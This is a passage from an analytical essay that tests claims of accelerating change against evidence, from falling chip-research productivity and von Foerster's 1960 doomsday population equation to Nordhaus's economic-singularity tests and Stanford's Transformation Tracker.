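where t is the number of years since 1971. By 2014 it would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. This assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. If extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, progress on a fixed budget would have slowed less.

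These figures count against both of Kurzweil's feedback loops. In the first, better technology keeps growth exponential without extra resources, but growth in chip density would have slowed without them. In the second, the growth rate rises in proportion to resources, so an 18-fold increase in resources should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but it stayed at about two years. The figures do not contradict the more modest claim that chip density grows exponentially.

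Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling had to add 32 million times as many transistors to each chip, and it is not surprising that this took more people. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen more than a millionfold. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but Kurzweil's law concerns percentage growth, so the percentage measure is the right one for testing it.

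The 18-fold figure may overstate the rise in research effort, because chip makers' research budgets pay for things other than fitting more transistors on a chip. If half of the increase had gone to other purposes, research effort would have risen about ninefold, and productivity would still have fallen steeply.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which is based on how later authors cite a work. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the work but none of the work's own references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these values over five years. A score near 1 means the work has displaced what came before, and a score near −1 means it has consolidated earlier work.

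The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, and patents showed a similar decline from 1980. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total grew, so their share shrank. Even a constant number falls short of the rapid increase one would expect if the overall rate of change doubled every decade.

However, much of the decline may come from faulty records. A paper whose references are missing from the database scores 1 if anyone cites it, because the database can't show that later papers also cite its references. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that such entries were much more common in older data and attributed the decline to them. Suppose, for example, that all other papers always average 0.02 and that the share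 of entries without references falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. The overall average then drops by two thirds, from 0.118 to 0.040, although the science hasn't changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they allow for these entries. Longer reference lists could also lower the score by giving later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's sources. Until researchers agree on how to correct for both effects, the CD index is much weaker evidence than the number of researchers behind Moore's law.

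### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a reason for falling research productivity, which they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they apply this to the brain. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined each structure in the brain for a particular job. Kling thinks the same brake applies to cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers countered that Newton had made a hopelessly complex world simpler.

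Allen and Greaves used the complexity brake to argue that the Singularity would not come by 2045. Faster hardware is not enough, because human-level AI also needs new software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they considered to get that software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they gave no comparable measures of progress in brain science or AI. Without such measures, one can't tell whether slow progress is too slow for a deadline more than thirty years away.

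Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the main exchanges. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like Kurzweil's "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that they were confusing one paradigm, such as vacuum tubes, with the longer trend. He compared his law to thermodynamics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas very accurately although nobody can predict the path of any one molecule.

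The comparison with a gas is weak. A small container of gas holds more than 10²⁰ molecules, so their random motions average out almost perfectly. Computing, by contrast, has had about five paradigms, and a recession or an export ban can affect every chip maker at once. In past cost records, such shocks accumulated and forecasts became less accurate with each year.

Kurzweil had a better answer on the brain. He estimated that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information, yet the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Most of the structure must therefore repeat, and he put the number of similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex at about a billion. This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit has a separate design. But a short description can still be hard to understand, just as people have spent centuries working out the consequences of chess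 rules that fit on a page.

Allen and Greaves thought that advanced AI software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. Developers of large language models have since made enormous progress without that understanding, mostly by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. They took the third of the three routes, and the brake on brain science did not prevent this. Kurzweil had also expected brain research to contribute more than it did. The brake may still apply to AI research itself, but only figures for research effort and results can show how strongly. For chips, the exponent β is one such figure.

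### Nordmann's grandmother

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, doubted that technological change had accelerated at all. A philosopher born in 1956, he compared his own lifetime with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime. He had mainly seen the development of information technology, along with the contraceptive pill and a few Moon landings that led to little.

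His list has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because one person chose the events. A reader who had shared his impression tried listing the changes since about 1957, from integrated circuits and pacemakers to container shipping, and came to disagree with him. Child mortality is better evidence because it has a fixed definition, but it cannot keep falling by the same number of deaths. If 20 children in 100 die, an 80 percent fall saves 16 of them, and a second 80 percent fall saves only about three more. The measure would show shrinking benefits even if medicine kept improving at the same rate.

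Nordmann was also right to distrust a particular extrapolation, though he was too dismissive of the technology. People could send 2 bits per minute from their brains to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts wrongly concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. But in 2023 Willett and colleagues reported that a brain implant had let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words per minute, about two fifths of the speed of normal conversation. That is about 60 times the 2006 rate, or a doubling every three years, compared with a doubling time of less than one year from 2002 to 2006.

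### How much AI would have to help

Huebner suggested that the decline might reflect the limits of the human brain, and he named AI among the inventions that could reverse it. The table uses the figures for Moore's law to show how large AI's effect would have to be, assuming that the number of human researchers stays fixed and AI supplies all further growth in research capacity.

| Aim for chip density | Extra research capacity needed |
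|---|---|
| Keep doubling every two years | About 7 percent more each year |
| Restore the research productivity of the early 1970s | 18 times as much per researcher |
| Make the growth rate rise as in Kurzweil's formula for computing | About 8 percent more each year, and gradually more |

A single improvement, however large, only postpones the slowdown. If AI doubled every researcher's output once, it would make up for about ten years of falling productivity. Growth could sustain itself only if better chips made AI a better researcher. Each doubling of density would have to add more than 14 percent to research capacity, since 2^0.19 is about 1.14. With a fixed human staff, growth accelerates above that threshold, much as Kurzweil claims, and slows below it. The threshold is far higher for the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues estimate β there at about 3, so research capacity would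 have to grow about eightfold each time productivity doubled.

AI also has to help with nearly all the steps of research. If it made half of the work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, output would only double. An 18-fold gain requires AI to speed up at least 94 percent of the work.

Some of the first measured effects were much smaller than this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026 METR reported that returning participants in a follow-up trial took about 18 percent less time with AI. The margin of error included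 no effect, but METR thought the result probably underestimated the speedup, because many programmers now avoided tasks that they might have to do without AI.

Taking 18 percent less time means producing about 22 percent more per hour. In chip research, a gain of that size would offset roughly three years of declining productivity. But both trials measured help with individual programming tasks, and AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the trials are a poor guide to what current systems can do on whole research projects.

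Studies of scientists report larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 percent. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, and papers differ in how much progress they represent. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by one of its former doctoral students. The paper had seemed to offer more direct evidence, reporting that an AI tool helped a company's scientists discover 44 percent more materials.

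Hours saved and papers published also leave out the cost of the AI. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, so a laboratory that doubles its results by doubling its spending has not become more productive, even if the extra money goes to computing instead of salaries. AI would reverse their finding for chips if density kept doubling every two years while total research spending, adjusted for wages and including computing, stopped growing. If density doubled faster and faster on the same budget, it would show the self-sustaining acceleration Kurzweil describes.

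## Long-run growth of population and output

Even if each researcher achieves less over time, progress can speed up if the number of researchers grows fast enough. For most of history that number depended on world population, which had been growing ever faster for thousands of years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, who studied self-regulating systems at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used this record to derive an acceleration law with an exact date, which they published in Science as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

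### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people in year t. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. In mid-November 2026 the bracket reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the number of remaining years halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

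The paper also gave a reason for the curve. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population may grow faster. They wrote this as

dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k),

where a₀ is a constant and k is the 0.99 of the fitted curve. Exponential growth would have N to the power of 1. Here the power is about 2, so doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate.

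The choice of day was a joke. The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to the 1960 paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are measured from the date fitted in 1960, not from an observed event, so they are not a real hindcast.

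People still disagree about how seriously von Foerster meant the rest. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek appeal to limit population growth. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, found his intentions harder to determine in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). Von Foerster had trained as a magician, never broke character and defended the article with spirit against its critics. The equation makes definite predictions regardless of what he intended.

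### When the failure became visible

The table compares the equation with the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* and its growth rates. All values are mid-year. The equation's growth rate is always 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so the last column divides 0.99 by the actual growth rate to give the years that would remain if the population were on such a curve.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Equation's growth rate | Actual growth rate | Doomsday implied by actual growth |
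|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | – | – |
| 1963 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2010 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2029 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2047 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2073 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% | 1.0% | 2121 |

For more than thirty years, the actual population was larger than the equation predicted. MacEachern dates the reversal to around 1993 in *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), while Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the prediction in 1994. In the World Bank's figures, the equation's prediction overtakes the actual population between mid-1993 and mid-1994.

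The equation's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in 1963 and fell below the equation's rate around 1975. The implied doomsday date, which would stay fixed if growth were truly hyperbolic, moved from 2010 to 2121 in 57 years, or almost two years for each year that passed.

Supporters of the equation were looking at the size of the population rather than its growth rate. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, since the population was about 7 percent above the equation's figure. But it was growing by 1.8 percent a year, and the equation required 2.5 percent. A population is the result of all past growth, so it can stay on an accelerating curve for years after the acceleration has ended.

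The equation is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If doomsday were ten years later, the population should have grown by about 8 percent in 2024, but the World Bank's *Population Growth for World* puts actual growth at 0.96 percent. There were about 8.3 billion people by October 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

Assuming a constant growth rate would have given a better forecast than the equation did. Starting from the actual population of 1960 and keeping the equation's growth rate for that year gives 5.5 billion people for 2000 and 7.4 billion for 2020. The forecast for 2000 is 11 percent too low, about the same size of error as the equation's overestimate, but the forecast for 2020 is only 6 percent too low. This was partly luck, because actual growth was above that rate until the mid-1990s and has been below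 it since.

### Fewer children

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because famine or crowding killed them. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation, but the paper proposed almost exactly the fall in births that happened. Its "people-stat", a thermostat for population, would cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children.

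The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. A defender could argue that the forecast never failed because this condition wasn't met, but one could excuse any failed extrapolation the same way. A useful condition has to describe something other than the forecast, such as the number of children per family.

The slowdown will probably continue. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier.

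### From people to ideas and back

Von Foerster's coalitions against nature were a loose idea. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) made it precise in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, with a loop of three steps:

1. *People produce ideas.* Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology, A, therefore grows at a rate proportional to population: (dA/dt)/A = c·N.
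2. *Ideas raise output.* Land is fixed, so output is Y = A·N^α, where α is less than 1. Extra workers add less and less unless technology improves.
3. *Output produces people.* When food is plentiful, more children survive, until output per person falls back to a subsistence level, y. The population is then N = (A/y)^(1/(1 − α)).

If α is one half, for example, doubling A quadruples the population. Putting the steps together gives

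(dN/dt)/N = c·N/(1 − α),

so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. This is von Foerster's hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1.

Kremer checked the model against population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population until recent decades. This is a weak test, because the hyperbola had already fitted similar data. His other test was better, because the result could easily have contradicted the model. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. Larger regions had room for more people, so they should have had more ideas and developed better technology. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had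 died out. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

The third step failed in the twentieth century. As families grew richer they had fewer children, and extra output raised incomes instead of population. Kremer included this in an extended version of his model, but only thirty years after growth had peaked, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

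### Hanson's growth phases

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson interpreted the same history differently. He described a world economy that grew exponentially for a very long time, then switched to much faster exponential growth, and later switched again, rather than accelerating continuously.

| Phase | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous phase |
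|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

Hanson treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry, still approaching the full industrial rate, at which the world economy would double every 6.3 years. It has never doubled that quickly. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a phase might begin within the next century.

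The pattern has only two transitions, so "weakly" is the right word. The model also doesn't explain what causes a new phase, so it doesn't identify any advance signs of one. But it shows that a history of rising growth rates need not lead to infinity at any date. On Hanson's reading, today's growth rate could stay the same for decades and then jump.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Real economies suffer plagues and wars, which neither von Foerster's curve nor Hanson's phases include. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to a model of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Without the shocks, the core of the model is

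dY/dt = s·Y^(1 + B),

where s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. The effects of shocks last, so a bad century can delay the explosion by much longer than a century.

Roodman fitted the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and obtained a positive B. In the model, the explosion is inevitable, and the shocks only make its date uncertain, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not believe in infinite output and took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run.

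Recent growth has been surprisingly slow by the model's standards. In a rough calculation that ignores the shocks, an economy growing at rate g reaches infinite output after 1/(B·g) years. If B is 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate, and world output grows by 3 percent a year, that takes 67 years, or until about 2086 counting from 2019. To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have needed to grow by about 7 percent in 2019. World population growth also fell below its predicted rate from 1975 onwards, when population itself was still above its predicted level.

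One or two decades of slow growth can't refute Roodman's model, because it includes random shocks that allow for them. Reaching the end of 2047 without an explosion wouldn't refute it either, because the chance of an explosion by then is only 50% under the model. A fair test would use a date by which an explosion is almost certain under the model, or count how often actual growth falls in the lowest tenth of the model's predictions.

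### What the ancient data can show

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubted that anyone could tell whether growth had accelerated steadily or in a few jumps. The two accounts differ mainly about the farming age. If growth was hyperbolic, its rate should have risen gradually between about 5000 BC and AD 1500, whereas on Hanson's account of a few jumps, the rate should have stayed about the same. Garfinkel argued that population and output figures for those millennia are too unreliable to show which happened, since many of them are little more than guesses.

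The range of published estimates supports this. The US Census Bureau's compilation puts world population at 170 to 400 million in AD 1, 254 to 345 million in 1000 and 425 to 540 million in 1500. The table shows two series of estimates within these ranges.

| Path (millions in AD 1, 1000 and 1500) | Yearly growth, 1–1000 | Yearly growth, 1000–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170, 345, 425 | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 400, 254, 540 | −0.05% | 0.15% |

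Growth slowed on the first path and sped up on the second. Von Foerster's equation gives average growth of 0.07 percent a year for the first thousand years, and steady exponential growth at that rate would fit about as well. Estimates of output are even less certain, because historians usually have to multiply an uncertain population by an assumed income per person.

Defenders of the hyperbola can reply that more people produce more ideas, so growth should speed up as population rises, whereas Hanson's account requires a separate cause for each jump. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some acceleration, but the mechanism could work as Kremer describes and still matter less than climate, disease or the arrival of farming. They can also reply that random shocks would make a hyperbola look like a series of flat stretches and jumps. This is true, but it also makes the hyperbola harder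 to refute, because a record that fits Hanson's account would not rule it out.

Garfinkel's criticism does not cast doubt on the overall speed-up in growth. Even on the highest estimate, the farming world grew by less than 0.2% a year, and the modern world has grown many times faster. But the ancient data cannot show whether this speed-up is part of a continuing curve, and a forecast of another speed-up would need that evidence.

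### Interrupted or refuted

Von Foerster's equation shows that claims of accelerating change can be falsifiable. It specified a quantity, a curve and a date, so anyone with census figures could check it. By the mid-1990s, it no longer matched either the growth rate or the size of the population.

Some writers accept the failure but think the underlying mechanism still works. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argued that slower population growth cancelled the singularity because extra output no longer produced more people, and therefore more researchers. He suggested that AI might bring the singularity back by turning money directly into researchers, which would restore the third step in Kremer's loop.

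This changes the measure from people to output, and changing the measure can protect a failed claim. But it also adds a prediction. If AI can replace researchers and anyone can buy more of it, the growth rate of world output should start to rise as output rises. Someone who expects growth to continue at its present rate would not predict that rise.

It is less clear how much of the work AI would have to do for growth to accelerate. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy implies that research capacity must grow eightfold for each doubling of productivity just to keep growth steady. Suppose that AI does all the research and people still do much of the other work. With capital earning a third of income, doubling productivity would eventually raise output about 2.8-fold, so a fixed share of output spent on AI would buy 2.8 times as much research. For it to buy eight times as much,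 the price of AI research would have to fall by almost two thirds. At the recent rate of progress in chips, that takes less than three years, so growth could accelerate as long as computing kept getting cheaper and research needed little else. Cheaper chips will not be enough if research also needs slow experiments or scarce equipment.

If machines could replace workers in production too, the requirement would be much easier to meet. Output would be proportional to the number of machines, K, and a share s of it would go into building more of them:

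dK/dt = s·A·K.

Every improvement in technology, A, would then raise the growth rate permanently, whereas today it raises the level of output but speeds up growth only temporarily.

The revised claim is testable only if its defenders can identify when AI has closed the loop without relying on growth itself. If explosive growth is the only sign, they can explain any period of ordinary growth by saying that AI isn't good enough yet. They could instead choose a fixed sample of research tasks from many fields, including laboratory work, and count the loop as closed when AI completes 90 percent of them more cheaply than people. World output would then have to double within the next fifteen years, and double again in less time. If it didn't, the claim would be false. Effects on productivity and on capital's share of income should appear sooner.

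Sceptics who believe that the acceleration ended for good in the 1960s should likewise agree in advance that two such doublings would prove them wrong, and not dismiss them as a temporary boom.

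## Tests on today's economy

World output could take decades to double twice, but an economy heading for explosive growth should look different long before then. The economist William Nordhaus worked out which signs to look for and checked them against American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017).

### Nordhaus's model

Cheap computing does not guarantee fast growth, because people also want food, houses and nursing care, which take labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus therefore asks how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers. If firms then use over 1 percent more machines per worker, σ is above one and machines take a growing share of total costs, but if the increase is under 1 percent, σ is below one and the share shrinks.

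In the model, firms produce output Y with labour L and information capital K. The productivity of that capital, A, improves at a constant rate h. People invest a share s of output, and capital wears out at the rate δ:

Y = F(A·K, L) and dK/dt = sY − δK.

If α is capital's share of income and g stands for a growth rate, output grows at

g(Y) = α·[h + g(K)] + (1 − α)·g(L).

The long run depends on σ:

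- *σ below one.* Capital's share falls towards zero, and output ends up growing only as fast as the labour force. Better computers eventually stop mattering.
- *σ equal to one.* Capital's share stays constant, and growth settles at g(L) + αh/(1 − α). With a capital share of one third and h at 10 percent, output grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the labour force.
- *σ above one.* Capital's share rises towards one, and output becomes proportional to A·K. Growth is then h − δ + s·(Y/K), and Y/K itself grows at the rate h.

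In the last case, with h at 10 percent, the final term doubles about every seven years. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially, which is Kurzweil's double exponential applied to the whole economy. The growth rate eventually exceeds any limit, but output remains finite at every date.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of 1.25, and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for the Singularity, when capital's share of income passes about 80 percent. Workers end up with a tiny share of output, but output is so large that their wages also rise rapidly, by 200 percent a year in year 80.

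The timing is very sensitive to σ. In a standard version of the model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to (A·K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ). For capital's share to rise from 30 to 80 percent, effective capital per worker, A·K/L, must increase about 47-billion-fold if σ is 1.1, 71,000-fold if σ is 1.25, and 800-fold if σ is 1.5.

Consumers could also speed up growth by spending more on products that improve quickly. This could at most raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so it would not produce a Singularity. In data on 89 categories of American spending since 1929, Nordhaus found instead that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

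### The six tests

The table gives the results in Nordhaus's 2017 draft.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | Finding for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ is above one | Recent estimates range from about 0.7 to 1.25 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80 percent is reached only around 2100 |
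| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It has, although the share of computers fell recently | Positive, but the threshold is over a century away |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology, which would point to uncounted improvements | There was no broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

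The published version, Nordhaus (2021), has the same six tests and again concludes that the Singularity is not near. Its introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

The value of σ matters most in the model because growth accelerates only if σ is above 1, but the data can't establish whether it is. For 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimates σ at 1.08 if technology favours neither capital nor labour, and at 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them.

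The slow rise in capital's share is weaker evidence against a Singularity than the date of 2100 suggests, because the share rises slowly in the model too. With a capital share of 40 percent, σ at 1.25 and effective capital growing by 15 percent a year, the share rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 15, or about 0.7 points a year, not far above the observed 0.5. But with constant labour, output in such an economy would already be growing by 0.4 × 15, or 6 percent a year, and the American economy has grown less than half as fast. This slower growth is the best evidence that the United States was not on this path.

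### Other routes to rapid growth

Robin Hanson discussed an earlier version of Nordhaus's paper in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. He accepted that the data reject the model, but pointed out that it is "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity". He also thought it set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

Nordhaus's model leaves out research and assumes that technology improves at a constant rate h, however many machines there are. If AI took over research, h could rise, and growth might accelerate before machines had replaced most workers elsewhere. Capital's share of income might then give little warning of the acceleration.

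*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another route, in which economic activity generates data and data makes capital more productive. If the productivity of capital rises with any positive power of output, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This hyperbolic growth doesn't require σ to be above one at the start. Data eventually makes machines good enough to fully replace workers in any single task. An estimate of σ below one from today's economy would therefore not rule out this kind of growth.

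One participant in a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, counted its results as evidence against a Singularity soon, because a Singularity is supposed to make the economy much more productive and productivity growth had been slowing. But the participant did not especially trust Nordhaus's method, because it uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change.

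Hanson's objection therefore limits what the tests can show, but they are still useful. Several models allow a takeoff without a rising capital share. Every model requires growth to rise, but that may be the last sign to appear.

### The Transformation Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of economic indicators for AI. The set includes the Transformation Tracker, which updates three of Nordhaus's six tests every month. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains that the lab dropped σ because nobody can produce timely and consistent estimates of it, and uncounted productivity because no regular source exists yet.

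The lab also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because it expects the ratio to fall eventually as each machine produces more. Nordhaus's equations support this. Once output is proportional to A·K, output per unit of K rises by 10 percent a year in his simulation. The ratio measured in quality-adjusted units rises at first but then levels off. His negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a Singularity is near.

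The tracker now has 12 indicators. Two of them measure how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital, all the way down the supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could make more machines without any labour. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
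| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity, in labour productivity and in energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Contradictory evidence | None |

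The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence of a transformation.

To classify an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. It then simulates thousands of possible later values, using the size and persistence of past fluctuations. An actual value in the lowest 20 percent of these simulations counts as contradictory evidence, one from the 80th to the 95th percentile as mild evidence, and anything higher as strong evidence.

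However, the simulations are centred on the trend's value in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year. Suppose a share rises by half a point a year and usually stays within a point of its trend. By 2026 it will be eight points above its 2010 level and will count as strong evidence, although its trend has not changed since the 1990s. Both of the tracker's strong readings are of this kind. In each case, the lab itself notes that the indicator "continues its historical upward trend".

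The lab chose this because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. That is reasonable for Nordhaus's model, in which capital's share rises slowly for decades before growth takes off. But evidence favours one theory over another only if it was less likely under the other theory. Someone who expected the old trends to continue without a transformation would have predicted the same two readings. Capital's share could also keep rising for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher profits in industries with little competition.

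The flat baseline can also make the test stricter. Real interest rates fell for most of the period before 2019, so today's rates are far above where that trend would have put them, but they are only mild evidence when measured against their 2010 level. The lab could avoid the ambiguity by publishing two readings for each indicator, one against the 2010 level and one against the continued trend. Only the second would test for a trend break.

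The overall result also depends on the choice of baseline. Six of the 12 indicators reach the 80th percentile. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, six or more would do so only about 2 percent of the time. But two of the six merely continued their trends. Without them, four of the remaining ten reach the 80th percentile, and four or more would do so by chance about 12 percent of the time. Even this result is less unusual than the 12 percent suggests, because the indicators overlap, with several measuring software or computing equipment.

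### Kurzweil's growth claims and Kling's marker

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) tests Kurzweil's 2001 predictions about economic growth. He wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, which was then widely regarded as the limit. He expected recessions to be shallow and short, and wrote that the "underlying long-term growth rate will continue at a double exponential rate".

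Between 2002 and 2024, output grew by more than 3.5 percent only in 2004, early in the housing boom, and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The recession that began in late 2007 was long and the deepest since the Great Depression. Growth rates fell instead of rising, so Kurzweil can't defend the double exponential by saying that he described only what the economy was *capable* of. According to the foundation, he left the key paragraph out of later reprintings of the essay.

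In 2005, Kling proposed a more specific test. He wrote that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times as high as in 2005, the economy would have outgrown concerns such as the cost of pensions and health care. This would have required growth of 8.4 percent a year. In 2017 dollars, American output per person rose from about $54,000 in 2005 to about $70,000 in 2025, which is a factor of about 1.3, or 1.3 percent a year. The foundation's article gives $44,000 for 2005, but that figure seems to use a different price base, so comparing it with $70,000 would exaggerate the growth.

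Kling's marker was his own reading of Kurzweil, not Kurzweil's forecast, so missing it refutes only Kling's version. Kling also asked how anyone could know that growth was about to soar until it was almost there. His own figures suggest an earlier test. On the path he drew from Kurzweil's ideas, productivity would have grown by 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015 and almost doubled. By 2015, ten years before the marker fell due, it was clear that nothing like this had happened.

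### Free digital goods

Kurzweil acknowledged in his 2024 book that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called this one of the great economic mysteries of the decade. His main explanation is that official output leaves out most of the value of digital products. The computer he used as a student cost the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3.1 million dollars in 1963. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output, and many of the services on it are free.

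Kurzweil also estimates how much is missing. American adults who used social media spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020. At the minimum wage, that time was worth $287 billion. The same method gives over $1 trillion for all social media in 2019, compared with $36 billion in advertising revenue.

This explains only a little of the shortfall. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of American output in 2019. If all of that value had appeared since 2005, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. For output per person to have risen fivefold by 2025, uncounted output would have to be worth more than 80 trillion dollars a year, nearly three times the output that official figures count.

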